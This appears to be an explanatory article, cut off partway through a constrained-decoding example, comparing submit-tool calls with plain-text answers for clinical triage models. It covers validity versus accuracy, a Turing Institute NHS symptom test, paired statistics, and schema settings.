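# Tool calls and plain-text answers as output formats for clinical language models: effects on validity, errors and oversight

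## Two ways for a language model to hand over a medical answer

A clinical language model reads text about a patient and generates text, such as a likely diagnosis or advice on how soon to see a doctor. Clinics and researchers often need this output in a form that other software can process, and there are two common ways to get it. They can ask the model to write its answer as plain text in a set pattern, which a second program reads. Or they can have the model fill in the named fields of a machine-readable message, known as a tool call. The format affects how many answers are lost before reaching the patient's record, and it may also affect their medical content.

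Take an invented message to a symptom-checking service:

> Something bit my shin on Sunday. The skin around it has gone red, hot and sore, and the patch is bigger today than yesterday. I feel fine otherwise.

Suppose the right answer is cellulitis, a bacterial infection of the deeper layers of the skin, with a visit to a GP or urgent care centre the same day. A model could put that in ordinary prose:

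> This sounds like cellulitis, a skin infection that usually needs antibiotics. Please see a GP or go to an urgent care centre today. If you start to feel hot and shivery, or confused, go to A&E.

It could write the same recommendation as a bracketed pair:

`(cellulitis, Urgent Primary Care)`

Or it could call a "submit" tool, whose only purpose is to receive the final answer:

```
{
  "name": "submit_recommendation",
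  "arguments": {
    "condition": "cellulitis",
    "severity": "Urgent Primary Care"
  }
}
```

The example's bracketed pair, two-field tool and severity levels (Self-care, Urgent Primary Care and A&E, the British hospital emergency department) come from a test in *Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models* (Chan, Nanni and colleagues, 2025). The test used the tool with some models and the text pattern with others.

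Of the three versions, only the prose is much use to the patient, because it gives a reason and tells him what change should send him to hospital. But it is very little use for a triage queue. To put urgent messages first, the software has to compare one value across thousands of messages, and "see a GP today" and "I wouldn't leave this until Monday" are different strings even though they express similar urgency.

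Disease registries have a stricter version of the same need, because they store codes from a published dictionary. In *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026) had five models fill in eight registry variables for 5,939 cancer patients. They accepted a code's exact written definition in place of the code, but marked a partial definition as an error.

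Some systems combine both kinds of output. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, in which the model returns a colour, a rationale and a suggested action. The clinician reads the rationale and suggested action, and the record software uses the colour to select an alert. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, yellow rings a bell that the clinician may ignore, and green shows a tick.

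### Tokens, tools and parsers

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its input, the prompt, contains the developer's instructions, the patient's message and any reference documents. For the plain-text format, the prompt specifies the pattern for the answer, and the developers write a parser, a small program that extracts the fields from the output. A parser for the bracketed pair might look for an opening bracket, a comma and a closing bracket, and copy the text between them. If the model writes "Cellulitis (urgent primary care)" instead, that parser finds brackets but no comma and returns nothing.

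OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* uses "tool" for any functionality that developers tell a model it can use, such as looking up the weather or refunding an order. The model generates a tool call, which names the function and supplies its arguments, and the developer's code, not the model, runs the function. With a submit tool, the code only has to store the arguments.

Developers describe each tool in a schema, which lists the names of the fields, the type of each, and which ones the model must fill. A field can be an enum, which accepts only values from a fixed list. In the shin example, severity would naturally be an enum with three values, while condition could be an enum or an open string. Schemas and calls usually use JSON, the notation of braces, names and values shown above.

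Tool calls and plain-text answers are both strings of tokens generated by the model, and software still has to parse a tool call. OpenAI explains that its system inserts the tool definitions into the model's prompt, in a syntax the model was trained on, and bills for them as input tokens. Tool calls can also come with enforcement of a schema. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, the strict setting restricts the model to tokens that keep its output within the schema, a method known as constrained decoding. With the setting off, adherence to the schema is only what OpenAI calls "best effort". Developers can also apply constrained decoding to output that is not a tool call.

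### Readable, permitted, right and safe

People who call a model's answer "correct" may mean any of four things: that a program can read it, that its values are among the permitted ones, that it is medically right, or that someone can safely act on it. The shin message shows that an answer can be correct in one of these senses but not in another.

| Output | Readable by the program? | Values permitted? | Medically right? | Safe to act on? |
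|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellulitis. See a GP today. | No: no brackets | Not checkable | Yes | Yes, if a person sees it |
| (cellulitis, GP today) | Yes | No: "GP today" is not a level | Yes | Yes, if a person sees it |
| (insect bite, Urgent Primary Care) | Yes | Yes | Severity only | Probably: a GP will examine the leg |
| (insect bite, Self-care) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

An answer that passes the first two tests is valid. Software can check validity instantly and without medical knowledge, so it is the easiest of the four to measure, and developers can mistake a high validity score for evidence that the system works. A study from outside medicine shows how large the gap between valid and correct answers can be. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) gave four models 300 invented restaurant orders to turn into JSON. Under an enforced schema, every output was valid, but the strongest model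 got the whole order right 81.3% of the time and the weakest, the very small Gemma-2-2B, 2.0%. In 41.7% of cases, Gemma accepted an order it should have stopped, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. These rates don't measure clinical performance, but the reason for the gap also applies in medicine. A schema can require severity to be one of three levels, but it can't ensure that the model picks the right level for the patient.

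Leading commercial models also show a gap between following a schema and filling it with correct values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from supplied documents into JSON. The models followed the schema almost perfectly, but the best one got 83.0% of the individual values right on text sources. Strict marking explains part of that shortfall, since "United States" earned nothing where the reference answer was "American". A clinical benchmark that compares condition names letter by letter would have the same problem.

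Medical accuracy and safety also need separate scores, because a reply can explain a disease correctly and still tell the patient to wait too long, an error called under-triage. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 respiratory questions to three chatbots and had physicians judge the prose replies for accuracy, safety and triage. Under-triage occurred in 4.7% to 13.3% of first-round replies, depending on the chatbot, and in 8.0% to 22.0% of replies to the questions that called for emergency care.

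Omissions matter even more. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), specialists rated thousands of possible actions for cases drawn from real consultations between physicians. Following the models' recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. This is a problem for any two-field answer. `(cellulitis, Urgent Primary Care)` is right in both fields and would earn full marks from a scoring program, but it has no room for the sentence about shivering and A&E, so whether it is safe to act on depends on who supplies that sentence.

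### Three choices that studies bundle together

A developer who picks an output format usually settles three things. The first is whether the answer arrives as a tool call or as plain text. The second is whether the model must pick values from a fixed list or may use its own words. The third is whether the model may generate intermediate reasoning steps before it answers.

Any of these can vary without the others. OpenAI offers "custom tools" that accept an arbitrary string, so a tool call can carry free text. Chan and colleagues had the model answer in plain text but gave it a fixed list of three severity levels. A schema can also include a field for the rationale. The position of that field matters because a model generates its tokens in order, so a rationale placed after the answer can't improve it.

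A comparison that changes two of these at once can mislead. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested several output modes on the same non-medical puzzles with four small models. The models got 26.8% right when the schema had room only for the answer, and 40.7% when they reasoned first and then put the answer into the schema. Nearly all the outputs were valid in both modes (99.0% and 100.0%). The exact figures deserve little weight, because this part of the study used only 20 problems per task type and Ray treats it as guidance for design. But a hospital that compared an answer-only tool with a text format that let the model reason before answering could well find a similar gap, and could easily attribute it to the tool rather than to the lack of room for reasoning.

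### Counting the answers that go missing

The share of answers that are valid and the share that are right combine in a simple identity:

**end-to-end accuracy = share of valid answers × accuracy among valid answers**

The share of all answers that are both valid and right equals the share that are valid multiplied by the share of valid answers that are right, because the number of valid answers cancels. An answer that the software cannot use therefore counts as a failure, even if its medical content is right.

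Suppose a service sends 1,000 messages through each format, with these invented results:

| Per 1,000 messages | Plain text | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 60 | 0 |
| Valid and right | 752 | 770 |
| Valid but wrong | 188 | 230 |
| Accuracy among valid answers | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| End-to-end accuracy | 0.94 × 0.80 = 0.752 | 1.00 × 0.77 = 0.770 |

The tool format scores 1.8 percentage points higher end to end, but text scores 3 points higher if the evaluators drop the invalid answers. To match the tool end to end, about 96% of the text answers would need to be valid (0.770 ÷ 0.80). The tool's perfect validity score is also generous, because in the cancer-registry study by Fuchs and colleagues, one model, GPT-OSS-120b, failed about one tool call in four.

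Dropping the invalid answers also makes the comparison unfair because the 60 lost messages may not be typical. Suppose they were hard cases, and the tool format got only 20 of them right. It would then have got 750 of the other 940 right, or 79.8%, against 80.0% for text. Almost all of text's 3-point lead would have come from leaving the hard cases out of its score. Comparing the two formats on the same messages avoids this problem.

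Rankings reverse like this in real data. On one of Ray's tasks, a true-or-false logic puzzle, models that were only asked for JSON produced valid output 33.3% of the time and output that was both valid and correct 27.2% of the time. With an enforced schema, the figures were 100% and 33.3%. Enforcement therefore produced more valid, correct answers overall, but among valid answers alone, prompting was more accurate, at about 82% compared with 33%.

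In *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT whether 300 masses in or near the ovary were benign or malignant. One prompt gave only ultrasound findings, and the other added a blood marker. Which prompt ranked higher depended on how inconclusive replies were counted. When they were counted as wrong, the longer prompt led by 224 correct answers to 220. When they were excluded, the shorter prompt led by 80.6% (220 of 273) to 78.0% (224 of 287). Both gaps are well within chance, and the inconclusive replies were failures to commit to an answer, not format errors.

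Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests faced this problem long before language models. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to sources of bias, recommends the "intention to diagnose" rule, which counts an indeterminate scan as a missed case if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods, recommends tabulating valid but inconclusive results separately from invalid or missing ones. A model that returns "inconclusive" as the condition, which Chan and colleagues allowed, has given a valid answer without committing to a diagnosis, while output that the parser can't read is invalid even though it may name the right condition.

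End-to-end accuracy doesn't show how many wrong answers reach the queue, which a clinic would want to know. In the invented table, the tool call is more accurate overall but sends 230 wrong answers into the queue, compared with 188 for plain text. Unlike the 230 wrong tool-call answers, the 60 invalid text answers cause an error that software can detect, so the service can run the model again or pass the message to a nurse.

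## The NHS symptom test that used both formats

The bracketed pair and the two-field tool in the shin example come from a report posted in July 2025 by Chan and colleagues, a team led from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The team wanted to find out whether an organisation with private documents could run a small language model on its own computers and get answers nearly as good as those of much larger models, not to compare the two formats. They used the NHS website's pages on medical conditions as example documents, and they stress that the prototype is not a tool for medical advice.

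The team treated the answer format as a practical detail and chose it according to what each model's software supported. Four models answered through a tool, three answered the same patients in plain text, and one table holds all the scores. Those scores can't show which format is better, even though the table looks much like a comparison of formats. Any hospital planning its own comparison would need to know the reasons.

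### How the test worked

The team downloaded 990 condition pages and removed one, on mental health, because it was a collection of other conditions. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to invent the patients. For each patient, they gave it a page and a severity level, and it wrote a message in the patient's voice to match both, along with details such as age, occupation and medical history. GPT-4o could decline if the page didn't support a message at that level.

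One of these patients is a 65-year-old retired teacher who had a hip replaced two weeks ago. Her hip is now red, swollen and tender, she feels shivery, and her temperature is 38.5C. The correct answer is "hip-replacement" and Urgent Primary Care. The test uses NHS page titles as its "conditions", even when a title, like this one, isn't a diagnosis. A doctor would more likely write "suspected infection of the new joint", which is more useful but isn't a permitted answer.

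Some messages were deliberately awkward. In the "hypochondriac" messages the patient adds unrelated complaints and a lot of worry, and in the "downplay" messages the patient makes light of the symptoms. The final test had 1,000 messages. A clinician reviewed a subset of the team's invented messages and found them suitable, but the reference answers come from the instructions to GPT-4o, not from a doctor's reading of each message. If GPT-4o made a patient sound sicker than its instructions intended, a model that responded to the alarming wording would be marked wrong.

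Before a model answered, a search program found the five pages most similar to the message. The model received short summaries of those pages and had to choose a condition and a severity level. For the condition, it could pick one of the five page titles or "inconclusive", and for severity, one of the three levels. The right page was among the five for 76% of messages, so no model could name the right condition more often than that. Thirty pages would have raised this limit to 93%, but the team kept to five because longer inputs made training too expensive.

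Because of this 0.76 ceiling, a condition score of 0.56 means that the model picked the right page in about 74% of the cases where it could (0.56 ÷ 0.76). In the 24% of all cases where it could not, the prompt called for "inconclusive", but the ceiling implies that this answer earned no credit. A model that correctly declined to choose therefore scored no better than one that picked a wrong page.

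### One task, two prompts

Chan and colleagues print their prompts in full in an appendix. They gave a tool named `submit_condition_recommendation` to four models: GPT-4o, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model o3-mini, and two open models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B. They used a tool because it "ensured simple and consistent parsing of the model predictions."

The other three models had to write their answers as "(condition, severity)", which the team extracted with parsers. One was DeepSeek-R1, a very large reasoning model. The other two were versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with extra training in reasoning: s1.1-32B, which another group had trained mainly for mathematics, and the team's own t0-1.1-k5-32B, called t0 below. According to the appendix, tool use "was not available" for these three models. For DeepSeek-R1, this was because the hosting service, Microsoft's Azure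 AI Foundry, did not support tool calls for that model at the time.

The two prompts are otherwise almost the same. Both describe the severity levels in the same words, supply the same pages and patient details, and list the permitted values. The text prompt has one instruction that the tool prompt lacks: "Do not provide any explanation to the output, only your final answer."

The README of the public code, the Alan Turing Institute's *t0-1*, describes tool use as a way to force structured output. Neither the README nor the appendix states whether the tool's schema limits the arguments to the permitted values or leaves that to the prompt. Restricting the condition with an enum would require a new list for every message, because the five pages change each time. If the schema accepted any string, a tool model could have returned "GP today" as the severity just as easily as a text model could.

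### Why the scores don't compare the formats

The scores below are averages over ten runs. In the runs without pages, the prompt listed all 989 conditions instead, so the 0.76 ceiling did not apply. A dash marks a combination the team did not report.

| Model | Format | Condition, no pages | Condition, five pages | Severity, no pages | Severity, five pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Tool | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
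| GPT-4o | Tool | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| o3-mini | Tool | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B | Tool | – | 0.53 | – | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Text | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| t0-1.1-k5-32B | Text | – | 0.56 | – | 0.51 |
| s1.1-32B | Text | – | 0.49 | – | 0.46 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are history and no guide to what a current model would do.

With five pages, the tool models average 0.55 on condition and 0.52 on severity, and the text models average 0.54 and 0.49. These averages mostly reflect which models were in each group, since no model answered in both formats. Leaving out s1.1 raises the text average for condition to 0.56, slightly above the tool average.

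Differences in training alone can produce a bigger gap than the one between the groups. t0 and s1.1 started from the same Qwen model and answered the same text prompt, yet t0 scored 7 points higher on condition and 5 points higher on severity. In a single run on the basic messages, s1.1 also underestimated severity over 40% more often than t0, for example by choosing Urgent Primary Care for a patient who needed A&E.

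The fairest comparison is between t0 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, because t0 is that model with further training. t0 answered in text and scored 2 points higher on condition and 1 point higher on severity. But its further training used 2,000 invented patients with reasoning and answers by DeepSeek-R1, which the team had asked to answer in the form "(condition, severity)". Unlike Qwen2.5, t0 had therefore been trained on both the medical task and the exact answer format. Testing t0 with the tool might instead put it at a disadvantage. The team found Qwen2.5 "more consistent for tool-calling" and used it to call the search tool in their chat demonstration.

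The models also differed in how much reasoning they could do. For t0 and s1.1, the team capped reasoning at 1,024 tokens and forced the model to continue up to three times by blocking the marker that ends its reasoning. They describe no such control for the other five models. The ban on explanations probably did little harm to the three text models, which all generate reasoning before the final answer. It could matter much more for GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage, so giving GPT-4o the text prompt unchanged would test the ban as well as the format. GPT-4o, a model in the tool group, also wrote the patients' messages, which may have helped it.

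Chan and colleagues don't report how many answers their parsers failed to read, how many tool calls were unusable, or how they scored either kind of failure. s1.1's low score may therefore partly reflect answers that the parser couldn't read. Suppose that t0 lost no answers and that unreadable answers counted as wrong. If the parser had failed on one in eight of s1.1's answers, s1.1 would have been as accurate as t0 on the rest (0.49 ÷ 0.875 = 0.56). A failure rate that high may be unlikely, but it can't be ruled out without a count.

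The same gap in reporting affects one of the team's main conclusions, that training in reasoning helps small models most. They compared t0 models of several sizes with the Qwen2.5 models they came from, and found a large improvement in naming the condition at the smallest sizes, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They write that at 1.5 billion "the only difference" is t0's ability to process the pages in more detail. But the appendix gives the answer format only for the largest Qwen2.5 model, which used the tool. If the smallest ones used it too, the format was another difference, and part of the improvement could have come from avoiding broken tool calls by answering in text. The team's explanation may well be right, but these scores can't separate the effect of training in reasoning from the effect of the format.

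With the tool, o3-mini's condition score was 0.27 when it had to choose from all 989 conditions and 0.57 when it had five pages. The researchers looked at its outputs and concluded that it considered too many possibilities when it had no pages to rely on. This strange result is hard to interpret because they don't state how often it answered "inconclusive" or named a condition that wasn't on the list. A clinic would treat those answers very differently from a confident wrong diagnosis.

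### The experiment that is missing

No later study appears to have rerun this test with each model answering in both formats. Newer triage tests use different cases and labels, so their scores can't be used to compare formats. *BayesBench* (2026) requires a single letter from A to D, where A is an emergency and D a routine appointment. *CARE-Bench* (2026) lets the model reply freely and records the kinds of advice in the reply, such as self-care or a conditional warning to seek urgent help. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) has four labels, including "urgent-clinician-review", which covers spreading redness and warmth and would apply to the shin message.

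A rerun of the NHS test would not need much new software. The evaluation command in the public code takes the prompt files as options, and has a separate switch for DeepSeek-R1's text answers. The main change would be to put every model through every version of the task. Crossing the channel (tool or text) with the kind of value (fixed or open) gives four versions, shown here with the shin message:

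| | Level from a fixed list | Urgency in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | `severity: "Urgent Primary Care"` | `severity: "see a GP today"` |
| Plain text | `(cellulitis, Urgent Primary Care)` | `(cellulitis, see a GP today)` |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of the tool, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the fixed list. The design can also show whether a fixed list matters more in a tool call than in text. In the right-hand column, a person or program has to assign answers such as "see a GP today" to a level, and should do so without knowing whether they came from a tool call or plain text.

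Everything else has to stay the same across the four versions. Each model should receive the same five pages for a given patient, and the prompts should differ only in the lines about format. All four versions should have the same limit on reasoning, and either all or none should allow an explanation. If constrained decoding guarantees a permitted level in the tool call, the matching text version should have the same guarantee. Otherwise, researchers will attribute a benefit of enforcement to the tool call. Researchers who want to include t0 would have to train two copies, one on bracketed pairs and one on tool calls.

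At least for models whose reasoning is accessible, the researchers could hold reasoning constant more strictly by letting the model reason once, saving the text, and asking for the final answer in each format from that same text. Any difference would then come from the last step alone. But this would not measure any effect the format has on the reasoning itself when the model has the format instructions from the start, so it would work best as an addition to the main experiment.

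The researchers should also report separate counts of invalid and "inconclusive" answers for each version. They should score "inconclusive" as correct when the right page is missing, which would be the case for about 240 of the 1,000 messages with the existing search. Reading the failures also helps, because a refusal and a malformed tool call can both score zero but need quite different fixes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts of AI agents in tests, which found both refusals and faults in tool use.

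### Comparing the formats patient by patient

Since every patient gets an answer in both formats, the analysis should compare the two answers for each patient, and not just the two totals. McNemar's test does this. Suppose one model answers 1,000 messages in each format, with these invented results:

| | Text right | Text wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | 470 | 70 |
| **Tool wrong** | 40 | 420 |

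The tool gets 540 right and text gets 510, a difference of 3 percentage points. The 890 patients for whom both formats were right or both were wrong give no information about which is better. That leaves 110 patients for whom only one format was right. If the formats were equally good, these should split about evenly, 55 to 55, and the test measures how far the actual split is from even:

**(70 − 40)² ÷ (70 + 40) = 900 ÷ 110 ≈ 8.2**

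If the two formats were equally good, chance would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 8.2 or more about 0.4% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 5 points. An analyst who ignored the pairing and compared the results as two separate groups of 1,000 patients would not find clear evidence of a difference, because a gap of 3 points or more would then arise by chance about 18% of the time.

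The same 3-point difference can also be weak evidence. If only the tool had been right for 235 patients and only the text for 205, the totals could still be 540 and 510, but the test would give 900 ÷ 440, or about 2.0, well short of 3.84. The two formats would then give different results for far more patients, with neither clearly better.

Some of that disagreement would occur even without changing the format, because a model can answer the same message differently on different runs. Chan and colleagues found that scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Researchers should therefore run each format several times and check how often two runs of the same format disagree. But they should not count ten runs on 1,000 patients as 10,000 patients. One solution is to average each patient's results within each format, then compare the averages with a paired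 test across patients.

An analysis of under-triage alone might matter more to a clinic. It would use the same four cells but count under-triage errors instead of right answers. With a different format, a model could become more accurate overall by sending fewer people to hospital unnecessarily, yet miss more emergencies.

The existing 1,000 messages would be enough for a useful first attempt. If the formats disagreed as often as in the first invented table, running each once would detect a true 3-point difference about four times in five. Detecting a 1-point difference as reliably would take about 8,600 messages.

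## How a submit-style tool call is generated and checked

Chan and colleagues chose a submit tool because it made the answers easy to parse, but how reliably a tool call produces a valid answer depends on its settings. With some settings, a model can skip the call or write a severity level that doesn't exist. With others, software blocks nearly every invalid answer before the model can generate it. The steps below follow the shin message through one call.

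### Writing the schema

The developer starts with the schema. This one, in Anthropic's notation, adds a short rationale field to the earlier two-field tool. OpenAI's notation is similar but uses `parameters` instead of `input_schema`.

```
{
  "name": "submit_recommendation",
  "description": "Record the final recommendation for one patient
                  message. Call this tool exactly once.",
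  "strict": true,
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "rationale": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The findings in the message that support
                        the severity level, in one sentence."
      },
      "condition": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Title of the best-matching reference page,
                        or 'inconclusive'."
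      },
      "severity": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["Self-care", "Urgent Primary Care", "A&E"],
        "description": "Self-care: no appointment needed.
                        Urgent Primary Care: GP or urgent care
                        centre today. A&E: hospital now."
      }
    },
    "required": ["rationale", "condition", "severity"],
    "additionalProperties": false
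  }
}
```

The descriptions are instructions to the model, because the provider's server copies the whole definition into the prompt. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the prompt template, which starts with a sentence telling the model that it has tools, followed by formatting instructions, the tool definitions and the developer's own instructions. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences per tool, so a real schema would be longer than this one. OpenAI suggests asking whether an intern could use the tool correctly from the definition alone. For example, an intern might ask whether a trip to the pharmacist counts as self-care, so the description of the severity field should answer that.

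The schema has no field for the patient's name or record number. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in anything their code already has. The application has a record of whose message it sent, so it can attach the record number itself, and the model can't file the answer under the wrong patient by miscopying a digit.

The rationale comes first so that it can influence the severity level. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* states that the output keeps the order of the schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* states that required fields come before optional ones, so an optional rationale would move to the end even if the developer had listed it first. Making all three fields required avoids this. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, so this description asks only for supporting findings.

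### From tokens to a stored answer

The application sends the schema, the instructions and the patient's message in one request. The model generates tokens as it would for any reply. By default, it can produce a tool call, ordinary text or both. A call starts with marker tokens that the model learned in training, followed by the tool's name and the arguments.

A parser on the server finds the markers, cuts out the call and returns it separately from any text. It is similar to the parser for the bracketed pair, but the main difference is that the provider maintains it. In its template, Anthropic tells the model that the output "is parsed with regular expressions", a standard way of searching text for patterns.

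For the shin message, a simplified response might be:

```
[
  {
    "type": "text",
    "text": "This looks like a spreading skin infection. If you
             become shivery or confused, go to A&E."
  },
  {
    "type": "tool_use",
    "name": "submit_recommendation",
    "input": {
      "rationale": "Red, hot, sore skin around a bite, larger
                    than yesterday; otherwise well.",
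      "condition": "cellulitis",
      "severity": "Urgent Primary Care"
    }
  }
]
```

According to Anthropic, its Claude models often write a comment like this before a call. An application that stores only the arguments would discard the comment, which here contains the only safety advice. A developer who wants to keep such advice should give it its own field.

The application then runs its own checks. It can count the calls, confirm the tool's name, compare the fields with the schema, and check whether the reference pages given to the model included the condition. Depending on the result, it stores the answer, prompts the model again, or passes the message to a person.

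OpenAI describes a tool call as a five-step exchange in which the application runs the tool, sends the result back and receives a final reply. This suits a weather look-up, where the model needs the temperature before it can answer. With a submit tool, the arguments are the answer, so the exchange can stop once the application has stored them. The application needs to send a second request only if a check fails.

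### Ordinary, forced and strict calls

For an ordinary call, the model is trained to match the schema in its prompt, but nothing forces it to. Anthropic gives the example of a booking tool that needs the number 2 and may receive the text "two". The same applies to models that a hospital runs on its own computers. vLLM's *Tool Calling*, part of the documentation for a widely used program for running open models, warns that in the default "auto" mode a parser extracts calls from freely generated text and that the arguments may be malformed.

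Newer models do not always follow a tool's schema better than older ones. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) investigates a fault in Pi, a coding tool that lets a model edit files through tool calls. Two recent Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added invented fields such as `requireUnique` to the end of a call, while older Claude models did not. In the failed calls Ronacher inspected, the real fields were correct, but Pi rejected the calls because the extra fields broke the schema. In one user's session, Opus 4.8 made this error about 20% of the time, and the errors stopped when Ronacher turned on strict mode.

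Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained these models with its own coding software, which silently repairs small errors, so the models were never penalised for them. This is a guess, since the training process is private. Whatever the cause, the fault appeared only in long sessions, never in response to a single fresh request. A hospital that tested its submit tool only on isolated messages could therefore miss a fault that appears after the model has searched a patient's record ten times.

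A developer can force the model to use a tool by naming it in the request. On Claude models that support this, Anthropic's server writes the opening of the call, so the model can only continue it. The reply then contains no text or reasoning before the call. Anthropic reports that forcing a call "should not reduce performance", although reasoning first may matter more for a difficult diagnosis than for a weather look-up.

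Forcing a tool call doesn't necessarily control what the model puts in the fields. In vLLM, forcing a call also turns on constrained decoding, which does control the fields. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate settings for forcing a call and constraining decoding.

Strict mode applies constrained decoding to the call. Anthropic guarantees that the tool's name is one of those on offer and that the arguments match the schema. But strict mode alone doesn't make the model call the tool. Leaving aside the exceptions described below, the combinations work like this:

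| Setting | Will there be a call? | Will the fields match the schema? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Forced only (OpenAI, some Claude models) | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Forced (vLLM) | Yes | Yes |
| Strict only | Not guaranteed | Yes, if there is a call |
| Forced and strict | Yes | Yes |

A triage service would want the last row, but several of Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, reject any request that forces a tool call. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* shows how to adapt a tool called `record_summary`, which works like a submit tool. The developer stops forcing the call, turns on strict mode, and tells the model in the prompt to call the tool. This leaves a small chance that the model replies in text instead.

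Anthropic recommends that developers who forced the call only to get JSON in a fixed shape drop the tool and apply constrained decoding to the ordinary reply. OpenAI similarly recommends tools for connecting a model to other systems and structured replies for giving an answer a fixed form. A submit tool that only stores its arguments arguably serves the second purpose. On the newest Claude models, a structured reply is also safer because there is no tool call for the model to skip.

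### Exceptions to the guarantee

Even in strict mode, a model can refuse a request for safety reasons, and the refusal may not match the schema. Anthropic's API returns the refusal with status code 200, which normally indicates success, and marks it only in the `stop_reason` field. Software that checks only for network errors would treat the refusal as a normal answer. Output can also reach the developer's length limit and stop partway through a field.

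Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of enum values either. The model may return a value in which the first letter of a word after a space is capitalised differently from the schema, with no error message. For example, it might return "Urgent primary care" instead of "Urgent Primary Care". A program that compared the strings exactly would find no such level, and a carelessly written one might drop the patient from the queue, so the comparison should ignore capitalisation.

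Providers enforce only part of the schema language. Suppose the tool also had a temperature field, with a minimum of 30 and a maximum of 45 to catch a misplaced decimal point. OpenAI can enforce those limits on its standard models but not on models that a customer has trained further. Anthropic can't enforce them and rejects any schema that contains them. Most of its programming libraries avoid the rejection by moving the limits into the field's description, where the model can read them but isn't forced to follow them during generation. Some then check the finished answer against the original limits.

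Developers can also lose strict mode without noticing. If they leave the setting out, OpenAI's newer interface tries to convert the schema to a strict one. If it can't, it falls back to best effort and records `strict: false` in the response. OpenAI's older interface is not strict by default. Setting `strict: true` is safer because an unsuitable schema then produces an error during development.

Restricting the condition field is harder than restricting severity, because a test like the NHS one would need a new enum for every message. Anthropic has to process each new schema before its first use, which adds a delay. It also stores schemas for up to 24 hours without the protection it gives to messages, and therefore forbids including health information about identifiable patients in them. A hospital's privacy officers would have to decide whether a list of one patient's likely conditions falls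 under that rule.

A single fixed list of every condition would avoid both problems, but it might not fit within OpenAI's limits. OpenAI allows 1,000 enum values per schema, and this schema would need 993 for the 989 NHS pages, "inconclusive" and three severity levels. However, an enum with more than 250 values can contain at most 15,000 characters. The 990 values in the condition field could therefore average only about 15 characters, the length of "hip-replacement". If the list is too long, the condition has to stay an open string, and the application has to check it afterwards.

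### The arithmetic of constrained decoding

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Constrained decoding works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

**p′(t) = p(t) · 1[t allowed] / Σ p(allowed tokens)**

p(t) is the model's original probability for token t, and p′(t) is the new one. The term 1[t allowed] equals 1 if the schema permits the token and 0 if it doesn't. The sum in the denominator covers all permitted tokens.

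Suppose a patient writes that his chest has felt tight on and off since this morning, probably because of a new gym routine. The schema permits only "urgent care" and "emergency care", and each possible answer is a single token:

| Next token | Original probability | Permitted? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| it depends | 0.75 | No | 0 |
| urgent care | 0.15 | Yes | 0.15 ÷ 0.25 = 0.60 |
| emergency care | 0.10 | Yes | 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 0.40 |

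The ratio between the two permitted answers is still 3 to 2, but the 75% probability that the model would have given neither is gone. If the software always takes the most probable token, it records "urgent care". It would record the same for a patient where the model had put 0.60 on urgent care and 0.40 on emergency care from the start, so a nurse looking at the queue can't tell these patients apart.

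The discarded number is the denominator, 0.25, the total probability the model gave to the permitted answers. A hospital that runs its own model could log this number and have a person review any message where it is low. Adding "inconclusive" to the list would make some of the other 0.75 count toward a permitted answer.

The example is extreme. The model has the schema in its prompt and has usually learned to follow it, so it normally puts nearly all of its probability on permitted tokens, and blocking the rest changes very little. The effect is largest for messages that fit the schema worst.

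### Why blocking tokens one at a time can reverse an answer

When the answer is a single token, as in the chest example, constrained decoding gives the model's own answers with the invalid ones removed. With longer answers it may not, because the software checks only whether a token could lead to a valid answer, not how likely the model is to go on to produce one.

Suppose a model must choose one of the three NHS severity levels for a patient it would most likely send to hospital. Its first token is "Urgent" with probability 0.60 and "A&E" with probability 0.40. After "Urgent", it would continue with "hospital review" with probability 0.80 and "Primary Care" with probability 0.20, where each phrase counts as one token for simplicity. However, "Urgent hospital review" isn't a permitted level.

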